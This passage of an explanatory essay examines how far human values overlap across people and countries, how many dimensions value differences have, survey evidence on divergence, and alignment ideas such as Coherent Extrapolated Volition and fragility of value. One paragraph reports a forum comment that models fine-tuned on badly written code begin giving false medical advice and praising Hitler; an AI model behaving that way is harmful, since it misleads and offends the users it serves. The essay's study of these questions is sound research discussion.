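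Voters' values also predict their choice of party fairly weakly. In *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen studied 20,464 people and used experts' ratings of where each party stood. Personal values accounted for 8% of the variance in whether people's chosen parties leaned towards green or liberal views or towards traditional or nationalist ones (a correlation of about 0.28), and only 4% of the variance in the parties' positions on economic policy (about 0.20).

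Moral concerns separate some groups more sharply. Hanel and colleagues calculated how much the answers of 21,933 liberals and 4,128 conservatives, most of them American, overlapped on the five concerns in moral foundations theory. The overlap was 67% for avoiding harm, which liberals rated higher, and 37% for purity, which conservatives rated higher. If the two groups were equally large, one could correctly guess a person's group about 82% of the time from their answers on purity alone.

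People whose values largely overlap can still come into serious conflict. Leavers and Remainers had much in common, but voters in the Brexit referendum had to choose one side. When two options look almost equally good to many people, a slight difference in how they weigh their values is enough to put them on opposite sides.

### From one value to ten

High overlaps on single values can be misleading, because people decide on the basis of all their values together, and small differences on each can add up. Hanel and colleagues compared British and Polish respondents in the European Social Survey on Schwartz's ten values. The average gap was 0.31 standard deviations and the average overlap was 88%, but these figures average ten separate comparisons and don't measure how much the two groups differ across all ten values together.

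To combine the values, suppose for simplicity that each gap is exactly 0.3 and that the values are independent, so that a person's score on one reveals nothing about their score on another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between the two countries' average profiles is then

D = √(10 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.95

Using D instead of d in the overlap formula gives an overlap of 2Φ(−0.47), or about 64%. Someone guessing a person's country would be right 56% of the time if they knew the person's rating of one value, and 68% of the time if they knew all ten ratings. With nineteen independent values and the same gap on each, the overlap would fall to 51%.

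Real values are not independent, because centred ratings must add up to zero and neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise and fall together. This can make the combined overlap larger or smaller. If two countries differ by 0.3 on each of two independent values, the combined overlap is 83%. If the values instead correlate at 0.5 and one country is higher on both, the second gap mostly repeats the first, and the overlap is 86%. If each country is higher on one of them, the combination is unusual and makes it easier to tell which country a person comes from, so the overlap falls to 76%.

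Countries often differ in the same direction on neighbouring values. Teachers in Singapore, for example, were well above the norm on security, conformity and tradition. The true overlap across ten values may therefore be higher than 64% for many pairs of countries, but to calculate it, researchers need the correlations between the values as well as the ten separate overlaps.

The objection is right about overlap, but it does not show that people from different countries are far apart. If we measure each value in standard deviations, the average squared distance between two people from the same country is 2 on any one value. For two people from countries whose averages differ by 0.3, it is 2 + 0.3², or 2.09. Over ten such values, the totals are 20 and 20.9. The average squared distance to a random foreigner is therefore only 4.5% greater than to a random compatriot, and the percentage would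 be the same with a hundred values.

Ten weak clues combined can identify someone's nationality fairly well, but nationality can still be a poor guide to how much two people disagree. A Polish and a British colleague are likely to differ in their priorities only slightly more than two British colleagues.

### What people think other people value

People can also quarrel over differences they only imagine. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two groups and asked how similar the groups were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the gap was 0.5 standard deviations, the true overlap was 80%. On average, people who saw two overlapping bell curves answered 78, those who saw bars for the two averages answered 65, and those who saw overlapping histograms answered 57.

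The effect was larger with real data on British and Polish values. Among 54 high-school students, those who saw all ten averages on one radar chart rated the two peoples' values as 70% similar on average. Those who saw separate bar charts rated them as 31% similar, and also thought that British and Polish people would find it harder to get along. The bar charts did not start at zero, so small differences looked large.

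These experiments show clearly that presentation affects judgement, but they are weaker evidence that people underestimate overlap. The scale ran from "very different" to "very similar", and someone who picks 60 may not mean that 60% of the answers overlap. The experiments also measured how people read graphs, not what they believe about other people before seeing one.

Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) measured what people believe about others' values in *On being better than average in values*. They asked 361 Americans, 286 Chinese and 346 Malaysians to rate the same descriptions twice, once for how well each fitted them and once for how well it fitted most other people. If people judged others accurately and the samples were typical, the two averages should match. The largest gap was for power. On a six-point scale, Americans rated its importance at 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others.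 The Chinese gave 3.45 and 4.03, and the Malaysians gave 3.30 and 4.19. Americans also thought others cared less about benevolence than they did, rating it 4.54 for others and 5.06 for themselves.

On average, these Americans' own priorities were much closer to those of the Chinese participants than to those the Americans imagined most people had. Across the ten values, the Americans' own average profile correlates at 0.95 with the Chinese participants' own profile, but at only 0.56 with the profile the Americans attributed to most other people. Leaving out power lowers these correlations to 0.91 and 0.49, so the result does not depend on that one value.

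Part of the gap may be self-flattery. People may understate their own interest in power, which would make their view of others more accurate than it looks. Elster and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to see one's own values as better than average. People also tended to think that whatever they valued most mattered less to others, which is harder to explain as an accurate view of others. A second American study gave similar results, even though participants rated other people's values ten weeks after rating their own.

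Elster and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people judge the values of friends and family fairly well and make most of their mistakes about distant groups. Correcting those mistakes may improve how people view relations between groups. In an experiment by Hanel and Wolf, people who saw how much Leavers and Remainers overlapped judged the findings more accurately, and thought the two sides could live together more harmoniously, than people who saw only the average differences.

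## Estimating how thinly people are spread across possible values

On average, people from different countries are only slightly farther apart in their values than people from the same country. But that comparison does not show whether anyone has priorities close to anyone else's. In a value space with enough dimensions, 8 billion people could all be far apart. A value space is sparse if it has so few people per region that most profiles have no close neighbour. Sparseness depends on how many independent ways people can differ, how finely we measure the differences, and how evenly people are spread.

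### Two claims about value space

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the claim that human values as a whole fill only a tiny part of all the values a mind could have. In *Complexity of value*, he argues that if an AI could learn nothing more from humans once it was finished, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data before it did acceptable things. The smaller the region of acceptable values, the more data it takes to specify. For example, suppose possible minds vary along ten dimensions, and human minds take up 1% of the range on each. Human minds then fill 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, of the space, and picking out their region takes about 66 yes-or-no answers.

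The other claim is that people are thinly spread within the human region. Neither claim implies the other. Compared with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, Ana, Ben and Chloe have almost identical values, but that similarity doesn't help them choose between patrols, a refund and home help.

The second claim came up in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. On 3 October 2022, a user called ExCeph posted *The Village and the River Monsters*, a fable about villagers who nearly fight over a problem that a little brainstorming could solve. ExCeph thought that much of human politics was like this. In a reply (collected in *All of ExCeph's Comments + Replies*), kyleherndon disagreed. Even if all desires stemmed from 100 fundamental ones, kyleherndon wrote, and each person cared about each of them to a degree between −1 and 1, people would still come into conflict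 because they would differ in what mattered most to them.

ExCeph accepted this, but thought it would be a huge step forward if people saw that only their priorities differed. According to kyleherndon, most people already sense this unconsciously, and the problem is how much their priorities differ. kyleherndon attributed this to "the human-sparseness of value-space", meaning that people are spread thinly across possible values.

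### Counting profiles

Whether value space is sparse in this sense depends on how many desires there are, which the commenters disagreed about. One thought there were almost certainly fewer than ten and probably only three or four, such as avoiding death, reproduction, social standing and exploration. Another thought sixteen was reasonable. Each then multiplied together the number of levels people can tell apart on each desire. The table compares the results with a world population of 8 billion.

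| Desires | Levels of each | Possible profiles | People per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 6.25 million | 1,280 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 16 | 20 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 10⁻¹¹ |

In the first row, everyone shares an exact profile with more than a thousand other people. In the second, if people are scattered at random, about 55% share a profile with at least one other person. In the third, there is only about a 5% chance that even one pair of people on Earth matches. The 8 billion people form 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 6.6 × 10²⁰ chance of matching.

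These counts depend on the number of levels as much as on the number of desires. Sixteen desires with only four levels each give 4.3 billion profiles, or nearly two people per profile. The number of desires also depends partly on how they are counted. ExCeph listed eight, and M. Y. Zuo, another commenter, replied that they looked like four desires that could each increase or decrease. ExCeph called that a valid view but added that none of them was a single quantity, since someone who is curious about one topic may not be curious about another. If curiosity about birds and curiosity about engines count separately, there are far more than sixteen desires.

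### From exact matches to close ones

Ana doesn't need an ally with exactly her weights, only someone whose weights are close. To measure closeness, suppose each of d values runs from 0 to 1, and N people are spread evenly and independently over all of them. The cube that holds one person on average then has a side of

s = N^(−1/d)

The table gives this side for 8 billion people, along with two other measures of how close they are. Distance means the straight-line distance between two profiles.

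| Dimensions | Side of the cube holding one person | Distance to the closest person, as a share of the average distance | Typical variation in distances between random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% of the scale | 0.3% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| 16 | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| 100 | 80% | About 60% | 6% |

With ten values, Ana can expect to find someone who differs from her by no more than about 5% of the scale on every value. That person would be a close match, although the count of exact profiles made ten values look like a borderline case. With 100 values, she would have to accept differences of up to 40% of the scale, and someone that different would hardly count as a neighbour.

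The cube grows so quickly because each added value gives people another way to differ. Half the range of a single value contains half the population, but with ten values, a cube spanning half the range of each contains less than a thousandth of it.

The last column shows that as the number of dimensions grows, random pairs of people end up nearly the same distance apart. The squared distance between two people is the sum of their squared differences on each value. When people are spread evenly, each squared difference averages 1/6, so the sum averages d/6. Two people may agree on one value and disagree sharply on another, but over many values these variations largely cancel out. The sum grows in proportion to d, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √d. Similarly, the total of a hundred dice is nearly always close to 350, even though each die can land anywhere from 1 to 6.

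If everyone is about equally far from everyone else, nobody has natural allies. kyleherndon seems to have had this in mind when saying that high-dimensional spaces make clustering "ambiguous and messy if even possible". That is right if each value varies independently. But if the population consists of two camps that differ a little on every value, more dimensions make the camps easier to find, because the small differences add up.

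### Whether people are spread evenly

Real people cluster in one part of the space of possible values because many share similar priorities. In most nations, people on average rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom.

It is easy to exaggerate how much closer this brings people. An evenly spread population has a standard deviation of 29% of the scale on each value. Suppose the real figure is 15%. Over ten independent values, people then fill only about 0.14% of the volume they filled before, so they are packed about 700 times as densely. But Ana's closest match is only about twice as close to her, and so is everyone else, so the relative distances between people stay about the same.

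Correlations between values matter more for relative spacing, because they reduce the number of directions in which people vary. Researchers find these directions with principal component analysis. Imagine every person's profile as a point in a cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. If λ_j is the variance along component j, the participation ratio gives the effective dimension:

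effective dimension = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

The formula gives 10 when ten components have equal variance and 1 when a single component has all the variance. In between, it gives more weight to components with more variance. If two components hold 35% of the variance each and seven others share the remaining 30% equally, the effective dimension is 3.9, although people vary along all nine components.

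National averages give a very low effective dimension. Teachers' averages in one nation typically correlated at about 0.90 with those elsewhere. If we measure each profile from the point where all ten values matter equally, the common order therefore accounts for at least 81% of the variance in a typical nation's profile. Even if the remaining 19% were spread as widely as possible, the effective dimension would be at most about 1.5. Nations mostly depart from equal weighting in the same direction, but we can't infer from this how many ways individuals differ.

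For individuals, the best clue is the circle of values, which researchers can draw on two axes. The method used to draw the circle preserves the pattern of correlations but not the share of variance along each axis, so we have to assume a share. Centred ratings of ten values can vary in at most nine directions. If the two axes account for 40% of the variance and the other seven directions share the rest equally, the effective dimension is 7.6. It falls to 6.2 if the two axes account for 50%, and to 3.9 if they account for 70%.

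Random errors in people's answers also raise the estimate, because they spread variance over every direction. If the true effective dimension is 3.9, as in the last case, but 40% of the variance in the answers is error, researchers would calculate 6.1. About four to eight is therefore a reasonable guess for people's priorities among Schwartz's ten values, and the lower half of that range is quite possible. A longer list of more specific values could give a higher number.

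At four to eight effective dimensions, some strangers are much more like Ana than others are, and clusters of similar people can exist. If profiles follow a bell curve, distances between random pairs vary by about 25% to 35% around their average, compared with 7% at an effective dimension of 100. A low effective dimension also affects voting, because the results of majority voting are more predictable when people differ mainly along one line.

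A low effective dimension helps less in finding near-perfect matches. When two axes hold 70% of the variance, Ana's closest match is only about a fifth closer than if the same variance were spread equally over all nine directions, because a match must also be close in the seven directions that vary less. Differences in those directions matter only if someone would notice them. The commenter who settled on sixteen desires similarly guessed that there may be 100 or more, but that most vary too little to tell apart.

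*Exploring Value Space*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, shows how easy it is to measure the wrong kind of dimension. It describes Twitter polls about sixteen features, including income, empathy, lifespan and grandchildren. The polls used twelve questions, such as which feature people would most like to increase by 1% in themselves, or which they would want mentioned in their obituary. Each poll offered four features, and a simple model converted the percentages into a priority for each feature on each question. Some features' priorities rose and fell together. Attractiveness, income, confidence, professional success and, surprisingly, lifespan formed one group, while serenity, pleasure, happiness and excitement formed another.

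The correlations that may make the sixteen features look like four or five underlying concerns are correlations across questions, and each priority is an average over everyone who answered. They show that attractiveness and income tend to matter in the same contexts. The effective dimension of a population depends on whether people who care more than others about attractiveness also care more about income, which these averages can't show. The polls do suggest that context matters a good deal, since the priorities varied widely from one question to the next.

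### Whether ideas can spread between people

In the LessWrong exchange, kyleherndon argued that sparseness could keep ideas from spreading. If an idea can pass only between people whose profiles are less than some threshold distance k apart, a sparse population may form a network with few links and many separate pieces. An idea would then die out near where it started unless someone made an extra effort in many places at once. This fitted kyleherndon's impression that political ideas rarely spread quickly unless someone near the top coordinates them. ExCeph replied that people on the internet can spread an idea without any authority, because they belong to several groups and carry ideas between them.

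Mathematicians call this kind of network a random geometric graph, and its behaviour is more favourable to ExCeph than one might expect. As k grows, small groups merge, and at a certain k one group suddenly contains a sizeable share of the population. This happens when people have an average of about 4.5 neighbours each in two dimensions, and about 2.7 in three. Mathew Penrose proved in 1996 that the threshold approaches one neighbour in very high dimensions, where an average of two neighbours each is enough to put about 80% of people in the largest group. More dimensions make neighbours harder to find, but fewer are needed to connect the network, because two neighbours of the same person are less likely to be neighbours of each other.

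Including everyone requires more neighbours per person. If people have c neighbours on average, about e^(−c) of them have none. With 8 billion people, c has to reach about 23 before the expected number of isolated people falls below one. People with extreme profiles are the most likely to be left out, because they have neighbours on fewer sides.

For ten evenly spread values, a threshold of k = 0.11 gives people about four neighbours each, enough to connect most of them in one group. The average distance between two people is 1.27, so an idea could reach most of humanity even if people could persuade only those less than a tenth of that distance away. With 100 independent values, the threshold would have to be about 60% of the average distance, and kyleherndon's pessimism would be much more reasonable.

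The calculation for ten values counts every neighbour on Earth as reachable, but most people hear from far fewer. If each person is in contact with 1,000 others chosen at random, k has to be almost half the average distance for three of them to be close enough to persuade. People tend to befriend those who resemble them, so the k needed in practice is probably lower. But the same habit can also divide a network into groups that rarely meet. kyleherndon thinks the internet works this way, as a set of echo chambers inside larger ones.

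An idea may also lose content as it passes along a long chain. It needs at least twelve steps of 0.11 to cross the average distance between two people. To keep the model simple, kyleherndon assumed that each person passes the idea on in full. If a tenth of it were lost at each step, only 28% would survive twelve steps.

A network of people also leaves out the position of the idea. Suppose each person between Ana and Ben can persuade the next one that the town should compare the costs of its policies. This idea can spread from Ana to Ben because it suits people with almost any priorities. But Ben will reject the idea that safety should always come first, whoever tells him. A connected network therefore lets people with different priorities share methods and facts, but it does not bring their priorities together. Nobody seems to have measured k for any idea, so the original worry remains open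 for strongly held values.

### Whether few dimensions make values learnable

If people's priorities vary in only a few directions, there is less to learn about them. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 LessWrong post, claims that humanity can align AI with human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain. The post suggests that the inconsistency many people worry about in human values may be a good sign, since compression that loses information would produce it, and compressed values are easier to learn.

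The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and works out what they are trying to achieve. It relies on a result that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Suppose an expert's reward is a weighted sum of n features, much like the weighted sum of goods for Ana and Ben. The following number of demonstrations, m, is enough for a system to perform nearly as well as the expert:

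m ≥ 2n / [ε(1 − γ)]² × ln(2n/δ)

Here ε is how far the system may fall short, and δ is the probability that it falls short by more than that. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks. A factor of 0.9 means about 10 steps, and 0.99 means about 100.

The formula comes from averaging over the demonstrations to estimate how much of each feature the expert obtains. For the combined error across n features to stay within ε, the error on each feature has to be smaller than ε/(2√n). Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the number needed grows roughly in proportion to n. The logarithm adds a little more because, with more features, it is more likely that at least one estimate will be badly off. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the values in the post.

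| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes 20 billion demonstrations. With ten features, the number would be about 200 times smaller, which might be manageable but still not easy, according to the post.

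The direction of this argument is sound, but the numbers don't support its conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved how many demonstrations are enough in the worst case, so a system may need far fewer than 21 billion. Shortening the horizon from 100 steps to 10 also cuts that figure by a factor of 100, nearly as much as removing 990 features does. And the result assumes that the system already knows the features, which are a large part of what it would have to learn about human values.

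Watching people is also a slow way to learn their weights. With perfectly consistent answers, eighteen trade-off questions are enough for nineteen goods. Real answers are noisier, but the post's proposed test uses a number of questions much closer to eighteen than to 120 million. The post predicts that if human values have about ten dimensions, a system guessing people's choices between pairs of options will improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. A clear slowdown at that point would be good evidence for the post's claim, and researchers could look for it with an ordinary survey.

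The post also cites two studies of language models. In one, researchers separated human preferences into 2,048 components, and most of those that predicted preferences well were among the first 40. In the other, four components, which accounted for about 15% of the variance in a model's internal activity, reproduced nearly the whole effect of training the model to follow human preferences. Both results describe the inside of AI models, and a model trained on many people's pooled judgements could end up with only a few components because it has averaged away the differences between people.

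A commenter on the post offered further evidence from models trained on badly written code. Some of them also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler, and a few directions in their internal activity seem to control all of these behaviors. If so, a model's understanding of morality might occupy a very small space.

Another commenter objected that a single direction can stand for a complex idea. A model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number means something only to a mind that already knows what an elephant is. Similarly, a direction for goodness represents how good something is by the model's standards, and depends on everything else the model has learned about goodness. The first commenter largely accepted this, but replied that such knowledge must be limited, since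 a model with a decent representation of goodness can fit in 8 gigabytes along with everything else it has learned.

A third reply was that even if evolution gave the brain simple rewards, people learn their values from a lifetime of complicated experience, so those values can be far more complicated than the rewards. Genes may limit how many basic motives people have without limiting how much there is to know about each one.

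Despite these objections, Yudkowsky's claim and a low effective dimension could both be true. His claim is about how much data it takes to describe what humans want at all, while effective dimension measures how many directions people differ in. An AI may need an enormous amount of data to learn what counts as safety, freedom or care, but it can gather most of that data from everyone together. After that, it might need only four to eight more numbers to describe most of the difference between Ana's priorities and Ben's.

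## Judging whether the differences will shrink or grow

A few numbers may be enough to describe how Ana's priorities differ from Ben's today, but those numbers could change. People's priorities might converge as countries grow richer, or as people learn more and think for longer. Even priorities that stay the same will matter more if people gain much more power to act on them.

### Forty years of survey answers

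Modernisation theorists expected values around the world to converge. In the simplest version of their theory, industry and trade break down traditional ways of life, and other countries come to resemble the rich Western democracies. Inglehart thought people have to become prosperous and secure before they care less about obeying the group and more about expressing themselves, so contact with the West would not be enough. On his account, countries should grow more alike as the poorer ones become rich.

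Jackson and Medvedev (2024) checked these predictions against the World Values Survey, which has been conducted with representative samples in seven rounds since 1981. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 national cultures that took part at least twice, and kept the 40 questions about values that appeared in every round. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them by country. They then measured divergence by the standard deviation of the national averages on each question, which rises when countries move apart, and by how far each country's averages lay from the world median.

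Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven questions with the strongest trends were about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

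A change of this size can alter how well nationality predicts a person's views. If the standard deviation between countries rises by 141%, the variance becomes nearly six times as large. Suppose country differences made up 5% of the variation in views on homosexuality at the start. If people within each country disagreed as much as before, country differences would make up about 23% by the end. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries grew in some and shrank in others, with no general trend.

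Averaged over all 40 questions, though, the divergence was small. A typical country moved away from the world median by about 0.003 per round on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. The divergence also slowed. Across 33 countries with data for each decade, values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the 2010s did not differ significantly from the 2000s.

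The results fit Inglehart's theory in the West better than elsewhere. Europeans, Australians and people in the Americas became more accepting of individual choice, while average views in Asia and Africa hardly changed. In both Hong Kong and Canada, income per person rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Over roughly that period, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Hong Kong moved in the direction Inglehart predicted, but more slowly than Canada, so the gap between them grew by half. Inglehart's defenders can reply that values change as generations replace one another, and that newly rich countries need more time.

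Countries near each other, meanwhile, grew more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similar values, adjusted for wealth and other national characteristics, strengthened from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. The size of the increase is uncertain because the first figure is based on only 11 countries and the last on 52. Jackson and Medvedev did not test what caused it. Neighbours often trade with each other, share a religion and prefer films and television from their own region, all of which could make their values more similar. Some non-Western countries may also have used their new wealth to reaffirm their own traditions against the West.

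*World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, agrees that the rest of the world is not following the rich West, but doubts that this will last. It argues that elites everywhere are probably closer to Western views than their compatriots are, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. The post offers no data for this, but researchers could look for evidence by comparing educated and less educated respondents in the same survey.

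The survey is good evidence that moral judgements have diverged, but much weaker evidence that priorities have. Six of the seven questions on which countries diverged most are about particular acts, and people can change their minds about an act without changing their priorities. A Canadian who comes to accept homosexuality may now care more about freedom than about tradition, but she may instead have dropped a false belief about gay parents or come to see the matter as one of equality. The question about children comes closer to measuring priorities because respondents could name at most five qualities from a list. Countries diverged on obedience, but Hong Kong and Canada converged on responsibility. The share who named it rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada.

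### What people would want after reflection

Surveys record what people think now, including their mistakes. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want without those mistakes. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would likewise work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

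Yudkowsky allows that people's extrapolated wishes might still conflict. Even one person's extrapolated wishes may be unpredictable, which he calls spread, or contradict each other, which he calls muddle. They may also be so far from the person's present views that the person could not understand them. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

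The AI needs a great deal of agreement to steer people into one specific future, and less to prevent one specific outcome. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The AI should leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and stop safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all.

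Under these rules, the AI could stop the town from burning its surplus, since Ana, Ben and Chloe would all object. If they kept their priorities after reflection, the AI would have no basis for choosing between patrols, a refund and home help. In the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace a poor first design, and he let humanity's extrapolated wishes determine whether to keep the rules.

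Correcting factual mistakes should reduce disagreement, but other parts of the extrapolation may increase it. A contributor to *CEV*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that people differ widely in who they want to be, so coherence becomes harder to find the further the AI extrapolates. Another contributor suggests combining people's wishes before extrapolating. That would make agreement easier but would also build everyone's mistakes into it, including Fred's belief about box A.

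In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses one of Yudkowsky's own arguments to challenge the hope that human values will converge. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. If a powerful AI had nearly all human values but lacked our dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated forever, a future he thinks would be worthless. But some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. If small differences in values between humans and an AI are disastrous, anyone who expects convergence has to explain why small differences between humans would be harmless. People have similar brains and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for their values to converge. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have refuted convergence, but he calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

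*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, makes a stronger case against expecting values to converge. Nearly everyone today wants health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of them, those who think a good life consists of pleasure will start to want different things from those who think it consists of getting what one wants. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

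Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. This is right if reflection has no preferred direction. A person who takes 10,000 random steps along a line typically ends up about 100 steps from the start. But if each step also moves the person 1% of the way back to the start, the typical distance levels off at about seven steps. The comparison therefore assumes that nothing pulls people's reflection towards the same place, which is the point in dispute.

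Many countries have abolished slavery and adopted democracy. This moral progress looks like evidence of such a pull, but Forethought gives three other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to win wars and industrialise first, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. None of these causes is certain to last. We also judge progress by modern values, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved towards them.

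Moral realism would make agreement more likely but wouldn't guarantee it. If there are moral facts, careful thinkers may come to believe the same things, but the facts may demand sacrifices that people would rather not make or hear about. If there are none, people have no shared truth to converge on. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They could also reach different answers because they reflect differently, for example by trusting their first intuitions more or less.

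However, Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard for convergence. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible, so even small remaining disagreements could lose much of that value. People could fall short of that standard and still come to agree about slavery, hunger and most of what governments decide now.

### What changes when people have more power

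A utilitarian and a Christian may work side by side to reduce poverty. According to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, with enough power the utilitarian might replace humanity with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a catastrophe. Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. People developed their moral systems to fit familiar cases, so they give similar answers in those cases. Someone with great power has far more options, and can choose one that is nearly perfect by one standard and terrible by another.

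How much the others lose depends on how the value of a good grows with spending. Suppose Ana controls all the resources, and x_k is the share she spends on good k. If value grows in proportion to spending, she maximises

0.6 × x_safety + 0.3 × x_freedom + 0.1 × x_care

Moving money from either of the other goods to safety always raises Ana's total, so she spends everything on safety. Ben rates that plan at 0.1, a sixth of the 0.6 he gives his own best plan, which spends everything on freedom.

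If returns diminish logarithmically, each doubling of spending on a good adds the same amount of value, and the total is Σ_k w_k × ln(x_k). A little more spending on good k then adds value at a rate of w_k / x_k. Ana's best plan makes this rate equal for all three goods, so she spends in proportion to her weights. She splits the resources 60/30/10 between safety, freedom and care, while Ben would split them 10/60/30.

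To put Ben's loss in terms of resources, let s be the fraction of them that would satisfy him equally well if he could spend it his own way. Cutting all spending to a fraction s changes his rating by ln(s), because his weights sum to 1. So

ln(s) = 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ −0.566

and s is about 0.57. The table shows what Ana's plan is worth to the other two residents on this measure.

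| | Value in proportion to spending | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's spending on safety, freedom and care | 100/0/0 | 60/30/10 |
| Worth to Ben | 17% of the resources | 57% of the resources |
| Worth to Chloe | 50% of the resources | 47% of the resources |

Diminishing returns help Ben a great deal but leave Chloe slightly worse off. Safety is Chloe's second priority, so she still gets some of what she wants when Ana spends only on safety. The 10% Ana spends on care does little for Chloe's first priority.

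Small differences in weights do little harm in either case. Suppose one person gives safety 0.46 and freedom 0.44, and another gives them 0.44 and 0.46. If value is proportional to spending, the first will spend everything on safety and the second everything on freedom, but each plan is still worth 96% as much to the other person as their own. The outcome is catastrophic for one person only if they care very little about what the other pursues. This could happen to two people who both want to maximise pleasure, if they have different experiences in mind and each thinks the other's are nearly worthless.

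Logarithmic returns do not prevent catastrophe if someone neglects a good almost completely. If Ana cut care to 0.1% and gave the rest of its share to freedom, Ben would value her plan at only 17% of the resources, the same as when she spends everything on safety. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value can ruin the future makes most sense in cases like this, where plenty of one good cannot make up for the near absence of another.

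People may also move from one case to the other as they grow richer. Forethought argues that the very rich will spend most of their resources on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on her own comfort and y is what she spends on a cause, both in thousands of dollars. Each extra thousand for the cause adds 1, while an extra thousand for comfort adds about 100/x, which falls below 1 once x passes 100. She therefore spends her first $100,000 on comfort and the rest on the cause. The cause gets nothing if she has $50,000, 90% if she has $1 million, and 99.99% if she has $1 billion. Two people with opposite causes could therefore spend their money in much the same way until both became rich.

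Today's billionaires do not behave like this. By Forethought's estimate, their fortunes would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. But they may pursue causes that do not count as philanthropy, and future technology may give people more ways to spend money on themselves. People's unlimited desires could also be selfish, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

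The calculations for Ana assume that one person controls everything. Carlsmith thinks people with different values have managed to live together partly because nobody has had that much power. In another essay in the series, he imagines a kind and law-abiding group whose members spend their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but under liberal norms they have no reason to interfere. If power stays divided and people respect each other's boundaries, growing differences need not lead to catastrophe, and trade could reduce the losses further. Boundaries offer less protection when people care strongly about what others do with their own shares.

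### Observations that would favour each forecast

Nobody has yet made the observations that would best distinguish between these forecasts. Researchers could test the effect of reflection within months by having people answer trade-off questions before and after long discussions. Changes in the differences between countries will take decades to measure, and evidence about how extreme wealth affects people's priorities may not be available until people have that wealth.

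| | Differences will shrink | Differences will grow |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | As Asian and African countries grow richer, young people there give the answers that young Westerners gave a generation earlier, including on trade-offs between values | Equally rich countries in different regions keep moving apart, even when surveys ask about trade-offs instead of particular acts |
| Reflection | Groups that start with different priorities, get the same facts and deliberate separately end up closer together | Groups that start with the same priorities drift apart, or end up in different places depending on which arguments they hear first |
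| Power | As people grow richer, they keep dividing their money among many goods in similar proportions | As people grow richer, each puts a rising share into one aim, and others see little value in that aim |

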